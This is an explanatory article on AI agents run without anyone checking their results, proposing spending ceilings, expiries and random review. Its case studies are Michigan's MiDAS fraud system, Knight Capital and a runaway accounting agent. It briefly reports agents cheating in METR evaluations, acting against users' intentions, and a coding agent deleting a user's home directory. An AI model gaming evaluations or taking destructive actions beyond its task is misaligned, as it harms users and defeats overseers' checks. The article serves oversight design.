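# AI agents whose deployers never check the results, and the safeguards they need

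## What it means for nobody to watch an agent's results

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, which plans and takes actions over many steps. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work, and some sources call it the operator or owner. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the finished AI system. Deployers often follow an agent's work on screen, but agents also run overnight, in batches of hundreds, or on behalf of someone who has since changed jobs, and sometimes nobody looks at what they did. An unwatched deployment is an agent or program in operation whose results no person reviews. Ordinary software ran this way for decades before language models existed, and some of its failures are better documented than those of agents.

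### How agents start work without a person

A scheduled job, or cron job, is a task that software starts by itself at set times. Anthropic offers such jobs for its coding agent, Claude Code. The deployer saves a prompt once, picks the code repositories and outside services the agent may use, and sets a trigger, which can be a time of day, a call from another program, or an event such as a colleague's proposed change to the code. The job normally runs on Anthropic's computers, so it runs even when the deployer's laptop is closed. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives an example that starts at 2am every night, takes the top bug from a list, attempts a fix and opens a draft of the change. A new job can read from and write to every outside service already connected to the account, unless the deployer removes some. Anything it posts appears under the deployer's name.

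An agent with periodic wake-ups starts at a fixed interval, checks its situation and acts only if something seems to need attention. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, called this a "heartbeat". In July 2026 the heartbeat ran every 30 minutes by default, and its message went to no one unless the owner changed the settings. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the newer arrangement, in which wake-ups are ordinary scheduled jobs. The standard job still runs every 30 minutes, but it now sends the owner a direct message when there is something to report. That makes up to 48 runs a day, or about 17,500 a year if the owner never switches it off.

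People who don't write code can do this too. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, paying users can have ChatGPT run a task every hour or whenever a certain kind of email arrives.

### Approvals, logs, alerts and outcomes

The word "oversight" refers to four activities, and a deployer can have three in place and still not know what an agent has done.

Approval means that a person or a program allows an action before it happens. In Anthropic's scheduled jobs, this is usually done by a second model, which examines each proposed action and can block it. Anthropic does not treat a job's saved prompt as consent to anything the agent later does. If the reviewing model blocks actions repeatedly, a question appears in the session and stays there until someone answers. ChatGPT's tasks also pause when an action needs approval. If nobody is there to respond, the work stops. Engineers call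 this failing closed, which means stopping when a check fails or an input is unreadable. No reviewer can catch every error this way, because approval depends on how an action looks in advance, and a refund can look proper and still go to the wrong customer.

Logs help only if someone reads them, and the label on a log entry can mislead. Anthropic marks a run as succeeded when the session ended without a reported failure. If the network blocked a request, a tool was missing or the agent could not do the work, that appears only in the full transcript. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* has separate fields in its run history for whether the job executed and whether the whole run completed, including delivery of its message, but neither field shows whether the message was true. OpenClaw also keeps this history for only seven days, and by default deletes the session entries of isolated runs after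 24 hours. An owner who discovers a fault in its third week will find no record there of how it began.

An alert sends a person a message when some condition holds, so it works only if somebody chose the right condition beforehand and somebody responds. In OpenClaw, an agent that deliberately stays silent does not trigger a failed-delivery alert. This is sensible, since most checks find nothing, but it also means that an agent that wrongly concludes there is nothing to report looks the same from outside as one that correctly finds nothing.

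Outcome monitoring is checking what an agent's actions led to in the world. For the agent that fixes a bug every night, it would mean finding out a week later whether the bug is gone and whether the fix broke anything else. It takes the most work of the four activities because the evidence is often outside the system the agent runs on, with a customer or in a bank account.

### How a deployment comes to be unwatched

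The simplest case is someone who launches an agent, means to come back, and does not. Anthropic plans for this in Claude Code, where a prompt that repeats within a session expires after seven days. The stated purpose is to bound "how long a forgotten loop can run". Users who want the job to run longer can recreate it or move it to the cloud version.

Results can also go unchecked because there are too many to read, even when nobody has forgotten the agent. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating. Its public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 18 incidents from these evaluations, which staff picked after what they call a quick and ad-hoc review. A company that runs thousands of agents to do its accounts has less reason to read the transcripts than METR, which exists to study such behaviour.

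An agent's results can also go unwatched because its owner leaves. Anthropic's scheduled jobs belong to individual accounts and are not shared with teammates, so a colleague who takes over the work does not automatically take over the jobs. Security surveys now include questions about agents that companies did not know they had. In some entries of Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on agent activity that outside researchers found on the public internet, both the model and the operator are unknown. This matters most to people harmed by an agent they did not deploy and cannot stop, because they have no one to complain to when the operator is unknown.

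The last route is hard to spot because everything appears to work. Anthropic suggests using an agent for a job that reads new entries in a team's issue tracker each weeknight, labels them, assigns each to a person and posts a summary for the morning. If the team stops reading the summary after a month, the agent still labels and assigns the entries, and the log still shows successful runs.

### How much an unnoticed fault costs

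In all of these situations, the loss is roughly the rate at which harm accumulates times the delay before someone notices. If an agent pays out $40 a day in mistaken refunds and its owner notices after ten days, the loss is $400. If nobody is watching, the delay has no upper limit, and the same fault costs $14,600 in a year.

Two safeguards limit the loss even when nobody ever checks the results and D is unlimited. The first is a hard ceiling, C, on the agent's spending, calls or volume, enforced by a system outside the agent that stops it at the limit. The second is an expiry, which gives the agent a lifetime, T, by stopping it or removing its access after a set date or running time unless someone renews it. With both in place, the loss cannot exceed the smaller of C and the loss rate, r, times T.

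| Safeguards on an agent losing $40 a day | Loss if nobody ever notices |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| Expiry after 7 days | $280 |
| Ceiling of $200 | $200, reached on day 5 |
| Ceiling of $500 and expiry after 7 days | $280 |

The model assumes that r is constant. If r grows, for example because an agent starts further agents, an expiry protects less well than the table suggests, while a ceiling on the total still holds. But a ceiling only works if it counts what is being lost. A $200 cap on the fees for running the AI model will not stop $40 a day in refunds, because the refunds come out of a different account. r can also be the number of people wrongly accused each week, in which case a budget limit does not help.

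Many products limit how often an agent can run but not how many times it can run in total. OpenAI limits a user's event-triggered tasks to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day, but the daily limit adds no restriction because 30 runs an hour is already 720 a day. Such a limit slows the loss, but the loss keeps growing until someone checks the results. Anthropic's scheduled jobs draw on the deployer's subscription allowance. Once that is used up, further runs fail until it resets, unless the organisation has turned on usage credits, in which case runs can continue at a metered price.

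Existing job lifetimes vary in what renews them. Anthropic's seven-day expiry limits a job that repeats every half hour to about 336 runs. Its cloud jobs have a more accidental limit. If the connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lapses, a job that depends on it skips its runs, and after 72 hours the job turns off until the owner restores it. ChatGPT's tasks may pause when they are inactive. These limits resemble a dead-man's switch, which acts, usually by stopping the system, when an expected human signal does not come. A working connection is a poor substitute for that signal, because it can easily remain in place after the owner has lost interest in the job.

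Neither C nor T bounds the loss from a single irreversible act. Suppose each run of a nightly job has a one in a thousand chance of deleting a customer database worth $50,000. The chance of a deletion is about 0.7 percent over seven runs and about 31 percent over a year of nightly runs. An expiry after a week makes the accident much less likely, but doesn't reduce the $50,000 loss if it happens. A spending ceiling doesn't help, because deleting a database costs almost nothing. Even if D is one minute, the notice arrives after the database has been deleted.

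The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, includes one such case on its *AI agent system users* page. In a record from July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an OpenAI coding agent deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. Only a safeguard in place before the deletion could have helped. A person or an automatic reviewer could have blocked the command, or the agent could have run under an account without permission to delete files. A backup would have made the deletion reversible.

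### The case for not watching

Review costs money, and for many tasks it costs more than the mistakes do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, argues for automated systems that monitor an agent as it works and can halt it or call a human. But it acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent, and that badly tuned monitoring can overwhelm the people who receive its warnings.

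Suppose an agent writes a news summary every night, and reading one critically takes five minutes of time worth $30 an hour. Each check then costs $2.50. If one summary in fifty contains an error, and an error costs the reader $5, the expected harm is 10 cents a night. Checking every summary would cost 25 times what it could save.

Partnership on AI would direct effort according to the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. Its examples of low-stakes actions are summarising content, scheduling, and writing things like biographies and résumés. It counts financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible. Scheduling a meeting can belong to both lists, since the agent usually sends an invitation. Anthropic's nightly bug fixer shows how a deployer can avoid the problem through design. It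 produces a draft, so if nobody reads it, the product doesn't change and the deployer loses only the cost of the run.

The argument is weaker against occasional reviews. Each error in the news summary is separate, but many faults persist once they begin. Suppose a fault begins about once in a hundred days and costs $5 a day until someone looks, and a review still costs $2.50. A deployer who looks every k days pays 2.50/k a day for reviews. Faults cost about 0.01 × 5 × k/2 a day, because on average a fault has run for half the interval when the review finds it. The total is lowest at k = 10, at 50 cents a day. In general, the best interval is √(2m/(fr)), where m is the cost of a review, f is the chance per day that a fault begins, and r is the daily cost of a fault. Looking every day would cost about $2.50 a day. Never looking costs nothing until a fault begins, and then $5 a day indefinitely.

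On these figures, the deployer should read some of the results but not all of them. Never checking is reasonable where harm is trivial or stops on its own, but this assumes that the deployer bears the loss. If an outsider bears it instead, an owner who saves $2.50 by skipping a review has no reason to weigh that saving against the harm.

### Incident collections and their bias

Public collections of AI incidents are the natural place to look for real agents' values of f and r. Editors at the AI Incident Database work from published news articles, court filings and first-hand posts. They create a record if, among other criteria, the event is specific and new and the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) caution that the database is not a complete count of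 incidents and gives no denominator for risk rates. They expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations or harm "unfolding as ordinary administration", which is what most unwatched jobs are. MIT researchers, who use a language model to sort the same reports, also say some sampling bias is inevitable because people submit the reports voluntarily.

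Under its editorial rules, the database includes near misses only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify. If a built-in spending ceiling stopped an agent at $200, the database would normally omit the case for the same reason, so it cannot show how often ceilings and expiries succeed.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents through news reports alone. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated matter. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. This works better for a crash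 than for a fault that emerges over two years through complaints and lawsuits. The OECD accepts that the monitor probably captures only some of the incidents and hazards that occur.

METR's list is narrower and more detailed. It holds 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, so it excludes honest mistakes. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. It also observes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could catch them all "if applied". This is good evidence about the 44, but an agent that had erased its traces would have had little chance of making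 the list, and nobody applies the monitoring in an unwatched deployment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. That would narrow the gap between what companies catch and what they publish, but the logs would still omit incidents the companies never caught.

The bias is large enough to reverse a comparison. If 50 of 1,000 watched agents and 50 of 1,000 unwatched agents cause harm, people might notice 40 of the harms in the watched group and only 5 in the unwatched group. A complete record of the noticed harms would make watched agents appear to fail eight times as often, even though the true rates are equal. Incident counts therefore cannot show how often unwatched agents fail, and a low count may only mean that few people were looking.

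## Michigan's unemployment system: two years of wrong fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to issue fraud findings against people who had claimed benefits, in most cases with no human decision. The state later reviewed nearly all of the program's decisions and published the results. Reports of AI incidents rarely include such a full count of what the system did. The agency overturned about 70 percent of the findings it re-examined.

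MiDAS applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and was not an AI agent. A federal judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But it took actions with serious consequences, usually at night, and nobody reviewed the results. A 2011 state law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20 also set aside money for software to detect fraud, as Undark reported in *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

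### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The most detailed account of the process comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported, and opened a case when the two didn't match.

Many discrepancies had innocent causes. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had earned each week, so the figures did not match. The agency also averaged earnings over time. For example, a worker might earn $650 a week for eight weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other five weeks of the quarter. The employer would report $5,200, which averages to $400 a week over 13 weeks, so the worker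 would appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. The agency recorded wages of exactly $733.45 for one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, in every week from early April to late June 2014.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic contact had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. MiDAS had no means of determining intent, but if no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant wrote that the error was not deliberate.

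The agency demanded the overpaid benefits back and, because it had found intent, added a penalty of two to four times that amount. It told Patti Jo Cahoo to repay $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then sent the federal and state tax authorities a request for the claimant's tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

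Even a prompt objection might not stop the agency from collecting. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested a $19,910 bill on time. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency read what he had submitted, declared its findings void and returned the money.

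### Why claimants missed the notices

MiDAS often examined benefits that had ended long before. Government Technology reported that the system reviewed cases from as far back as 2007. People who had found work had little reason to log in to the agency's website, where it posted questionnaires and findings for electronic users. The agency emailed them to check their accounts, but Cahoo said the message was generic and didn't indicate that anything important was waiting. She had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Her questionnaire came in May 2014, and the fraud finding came a year later.

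The paper notices went to old addresses. The post office returned several letters addressed to another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, as undeliverable, while the agency collected $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address by telephone, but it never resent the questionnaire. A returned letter is strong evidence that a claimant's failure to reply is not a sign of fraud, and a program built to fail closed would have stopped when the letter came back.

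The questionnaire also gave people too little reason to reply. The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to make clear that answering was not voluntary. The new form did not mention that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

Some claimants were partly to blame. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency, and Mendyk conceded that she had mistakenly reported the wrong wages. In 2023 a federal appeals court pointed out in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the four remaining plaintiffs had each received questionnaires, notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money. But the problem went well beyond a few careless people. State auditors concluded in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims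 System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

### How many findings were wrong

The first figures came from appeals. The Michigan Auditor General audited the software in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). According to FOX 17's report on the audit, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that reached them and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so these figures could not show how the whole system performed.

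The agency's own reviews covered people who had not appealed. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 percent of the re-examined findings were wrong. The Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) puts the count at 20,965 of 22,427. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the final review in August 2017 as *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It separated the cases MiDAS had decided alone from those MiDAS had passed to an investigator.

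| Findings re-examined | Cases | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| First review, automated findings | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the first review's cases are all among the 40,195, the agency overturned about 74 percent of the rest. The 93 percent figure is therefore accurate for its sample but too high for automated findings in general.

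Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, but 44 percent is still very high for accusations of fraud. The comparison also overstates how much the investigators reduced errors if the cases they received were stronger to begin with. Staff who decided cases could be applying the same logic trees as the software, so a person who followed the rules would reach the same wrong result.

In most of the overturned cases, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. In others, there was no overpayment, because the claimant had not earned the reported wages in the weeks in question.

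The agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. That is about 2,000 wrong findings a month over 22 months.

### Who noticed, and why the agency didn't look

People outside the agency noticed the problem first. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that he saw fraud cases rise sharply around the time MiDAS began. The judges who heard appeals were also among the first to warn about it. The agency stopped the automated findings in August 2015, 22 months after they began, and published an error rate 16 months later.

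Managers inside the agency also had warnings, according to a second opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2021). Stephen Geskey, an attorney who headed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, received updates on MiDAS every week or two and said she was unaware of any issues with it. She ordered the shut-off after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

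When the agency wrongly accused a claimant of fraud, the claimant lost a tax refund or part of a wage, and the agency collected the money. A business whose software sends mistaken refunds will eventually see the loss in its accounts, but each mistake that went unchallenged here improved the agency's accounts. In a Guardian article copied by the AI Incident Database, David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, accused the state of "balancing the books" at the expense of the jobless. Boing Boing (2016), relying on other outlets, wrote that the fines went into a fund that legislators then used to balance the state budget. This does not prove that officials wanted false findings, but it explains why the findings could go on so long without anyone at the agency having to investigate. CSG had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

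The agency also divided the work so that few people saw a whole case. Debra Singleton, who led overpayment collection, said she did not know the error rate and had no power to stop collection. When claimants called her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The bankruptcy unit assembled files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud findings were valid.

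Appeals could have supplied the missing information, but a successful appeal settled only one person's case and did not change the logic trees. Appeals were also slow, and the backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. According to the Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*, agency managers repeatedly complained to a top official of the hearing system about judges who criticized the agency, and the official then pressured those judges. One judge complained of being banned from hearing fraud cases.

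The agency also had a legal duty to investigate, but it still did not check its findings. In September 2015, a US Labor Department official warned that federal rules required a complete investigation before any fraud finding and did not allow an automated system to make that finding. Moffet-Massey disputed this, although the automated findings had already stopped.

### The lawsuits and the replacement of MiDAS

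Claimants sued in both federal and state courts. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered Michigan to stop collecting on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed each one (Associated Press, 2017). The agency settled that case weeks later and committed itself to the practices it had adopted after the shut-off (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

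After its final review, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Damages took longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman's case that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the settlement, Bridge Michigan reported, or roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency says the errors affected about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard. The Supreme Court had also ruled that the six-month filing period began when a person first lost property, which excluded one of the three original plaintiffs.

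In the Cahoo case, the trial judge refused to let the plaintiffs represent other claimants. In 2023, the appeals court gave Geskey and Moffet-Massey immunity because no earlier case had clearly made their conduct unlawful. Claims against CSG and Fast Enterprises, which built MiDAS, were still pending at that point.

A separate $55 million settlement concerns a later problem, in which the agency collected alleged overpayments before it had dealt with people's protests and appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2024, *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*). On November 9, 2026, the agency fully replaced the old system with a new one called MiUI. State officials want MiUI to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complex claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

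### No penalty on silence alone

The simplest safeguard would have been a rule that MiDAS could not add a penalty when a claimant did not reply. The software could still have flagged the case for a person to review. This would have held back Cahoo's $28,380 penalty until someone examined her intent. The rule works without an operator because an unreviewed case stays pending without a penalty.

Under this safeguard, a real fraudster could delay the penalty by ignoring the letter. It also does nothing for claimants who replied but chose the wrong option on the form. To protect them, the agency would have had to stop MiDAS from making any finding of intent. Claimants wrongly found to have been overpaid would still be billed for money they didn't owe, although for much less.

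### Halting when judges reverse too many findings

A second possible rule would stop new findings and collections automatically when too many appeals succeed. The threshold has to be above the ordinary rate at which judges reverse or modify the agency's decisions, which was 41 percent across all decisions in the year to September 2016. Suppose MiDAS halts if judges reverse or modify more than 30 of the last 50 fraud findings they decide. At the ordinary rate, a given set of 50 would have about a 0.2 percent chance of triggering a false halt. At a rate of 92 percent, judges would be expected to reverse or modify 46 of the 50, and a halt would be practically certain.

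The 92 percent includes dismissals and cases sent back, which this rule would not count. If those made up a quarter of the 92 percent, 69 percent would remain, still above the 60 percent threshold. The drawback of counting them is that the rule would also have stopped the agency's work on cases without fraud, where judges upheld only 21 percent of its decisions.

Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, or about 225 for each month that MiDAS ran on its own. At that rate, 50 decisions would accumulate in about a week once the first appeals reached a judge. If reaching a judge took six months after the 30-day appeal period, the halt would have come around May 2014, 15 months before the actual shut-off. The agency made about 67,700 fraud findings, including those appealed, or 3,080 a month. If it made them at a steady rate, the halt would have prevented about 46,000. If hearings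 took a year instead of six months, it would still have prevented about 28,000.

Choosing the wrong denominator can make the rule fail. If judges overturned 92 percent of the 4,955 appealed findings, they reversed about 4,560, which is only 6.7 percent of all findings. A manager who saw the 6.7 percent figure might have thought MiDAS was working well.

The rule is slow or unreliable when few findings are appealed. In Michigan only about 7 percent were, but there were so many findings that the rule would still have worked. A smaller program that issues 100 findings a month, with 1 percent appealed, would need more than four years to collect 50 decisions. If it acted on 5 decisions instead, a program with the ordinary 41 percent reversal rate would have about a 9 percent chance of exceeding the threshold in any set of five.

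Appeals also depend on claimants knowing about the finding and being able to contest it. In 2015, Michigan Public interviewed a man who had paid a lawyer $2,000 he had saved for his taxes. If the notices don't reach claimants, no one will appeal, and a halt that depends on appeals will never happen, however many findings are wrong.

### Sending a random sample to a person

A random sample avoids this problem because it does not depend on the claimant. Suppose MiDAS had picked ten of its automated findings at random each week and held them until a person had investigated. With 85 percent of findings wrong, the chance of fewer than five errors in the first ten was about 1 in 700. The agency would have had good reason to stop the automated findings within weeks of launch. Even over the full 22 months, the sample would have required reviewing about 960 cases, compared with the 62,784 the agency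 eventually had to re-examine.

Finding rarer errors requires larger samples. If 5 percent of findings are wrong, a sample of ten contains no errors 60 percent of the time, and a reviewer must check 59 cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

The reviewer would have to contact the claimant and judge the evidence afresh, since applying the logic trees again would reproduce their errors. CSG had proposed that an examiner review every decision MiDAS recommended, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing easier. Poor results would also have to stop the software directly, because Geskey's objections show that a warning can achieve little when a manager is free to ignore it. If no reviews came back for two weeks, MiDAS should have stopped issuing findings until they did.

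## Knight Capital and an accounting agent: spending with no working limit

A weekly review of ten cases would have exposed Michigan's software because the wrong findings built up over 22 months. Automated spending can go wrong much faster. On August 1, 2012, a faulty trading program cost the American brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In 2026 the security firm Mandiant described an AI agent that ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour. A hard spending limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss in both cases. Knight had set a limit but had not connected it to the trading program.

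### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the US. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account of what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The program at fault, SMARS, was a conventional order router. It split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

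SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked this to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop, and nobody tested whether it still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders, which was due to open on August 1. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. It installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. The setting now started the new code on seven servers but started Power Peg on the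 eighth.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others it did not own.

Staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused orders reaching those servers to start Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

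The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. A program could have done this check with nobody present and blocked SMARS from starting unless every server had the version planned for that day.

### The emails and the $2 million limit

Knight's systems sent warnings before any damage occurred. At about 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, they began emailing staff about an error in processing orders for early trading. Staff received 97 of these automatic emails before the opening, which described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them at the time. The wording can't have helped, since a message that an obsolete function is disabled sounds harmless. People may also fail to act on an alert they do read, as happened in OpenAI's test runs of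 July 2026.

The unwanted trades accumulated in what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not linked the limit to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so SMARS kept sending orders after the account passed the limit.

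Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions but not limits, so a viewer had to know already that the account's maximum was $2 million. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and its reports became inaccurate during heavy trading. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

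People at Knight noticed a problem almost immediately, so this was not an unwatched deployment in the usual sense. Most of the 45 minutes passed between noticing the problem and stopping it. An estimate of how much a fault can cost has to include that delay as well as the time it takes to notice the fault.

A connected limit would have made both delays much shorter. Knight acquired about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace SMARS would have reached the $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, so a $2 million position would have cost about $140,000. The halt would have come somewhat later, because some orders would already have been on their way to the exchanges, and Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. But even a halt ten seconds late would have held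 the loss to about $1.7 million.

Knight already used this kind of control elsewhere. In one of its trading groups, some strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and the SEC faulted it for not doing so. This check needs no dollar limit. If customers have asked for 10,000 shares and the router has already bought 10,000, the next purchase is wrong whatever it costs. The check would have served the same purpose as the counter that Knight moved in 2005.

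### What the market access rule requires to be automatic

Knight was legally required to have such controls. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and it took effect in 2011, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule covers brokers and dealers with market access, whether they trade for customers or for themselves.

The rule requires controls that systematically stop orders from entering the market if they would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also stop erroneous orders, which they should recognise when the price or size is out of bounds, too much has gone out in a short period, or the order duplicates an earlier one. PMON did not satisfy the rule because it showed positions only after trades had happened and could not block the next order. The controls must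 be "reasonably designed" for their purpose and the thresholds must be appropriate, but the firm chooses the numbers.

A firm must also have people review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. This gave Knight little protection. The compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

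Knight also had a warning the previous October. One of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate price quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved so that it would stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. Knight did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. While the losses were mounting on August 1, Knight lost that amount about every 70 seconds on average.

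### An agent and a missing value

The accounting agent's case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which Mandiant, a firm owned by Google, published in September. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade publication Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) retells the incident in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and argues for spending ceilings. Churchill's company, Workloft, runs its own unattended agents.

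A global financial-services provider had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and change the company's internal billing databases. When its formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted null value (a database's marker for missing data), the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 API calls, which are requests to another program or service. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live business transactions, although no attacker was involved.

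The company remains anonymous, and Churchill does not identify the model, date the incident or say what service the agent was paying for. The account also leaves out who noticed the problem, what finally stopped the agent and whether the company had a budget alert. It is unclear whether the disrupted transactions ran late or the agent wrote wrong figures into the databases. These gaps make the case much weaker evidence than Knight's about how people respond to a fault, but the published figures are enough to work out what a ceiling would have done.

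### A $500 ceiling

The agent made 15,000 calls in less than an hour and ran up a $50,000 bill, or about $3.33 a call. A $500 ceiling would have stopped it after about 150 calls, which would have taken just under 36 seconds at its average pace. The company would have saved 99 percent of the bill.

The calls may not all have cost the same. Providers commonly charge by the amount of text a language model processes, and an agent that carries its failed attempts forward sends more text with each call. If the price of a call rose steadily from almost nothing, the first tenth of the calls would have cost only a hundredth of the total. A $500 spending limit would then have stopped the agent after 1,500 calls and six minutes, while a limit of 150 calls would have stopped it at about $5. A deployer can use both limits, because some faults will reach one well before the other.

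Spending can exceed a ceiling that counts only finished calls. If 20 calls at $3.33 each are in progress when the total reaches $500, the bill rises by about another $67. The remedy is to reserve the maximum price of each call before allowing it, then release whatever the call didn't spend. A call goes ahead only if its maximum price, added to the money already spent and the money reserved for calls in progress, stays within the ceiling.

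The ceiling also has to cover all copies and runs of an agent combined. A company that runs 100 copies with a separate $500 ceiling for each can lose $50,000. A job that runs every hour with a new $500 ceiling each time can lose $12,000 a day. An unwatched deployment therefore needs a lifetime ceiling on the whole account's spending, as well as a ceiling on each run.

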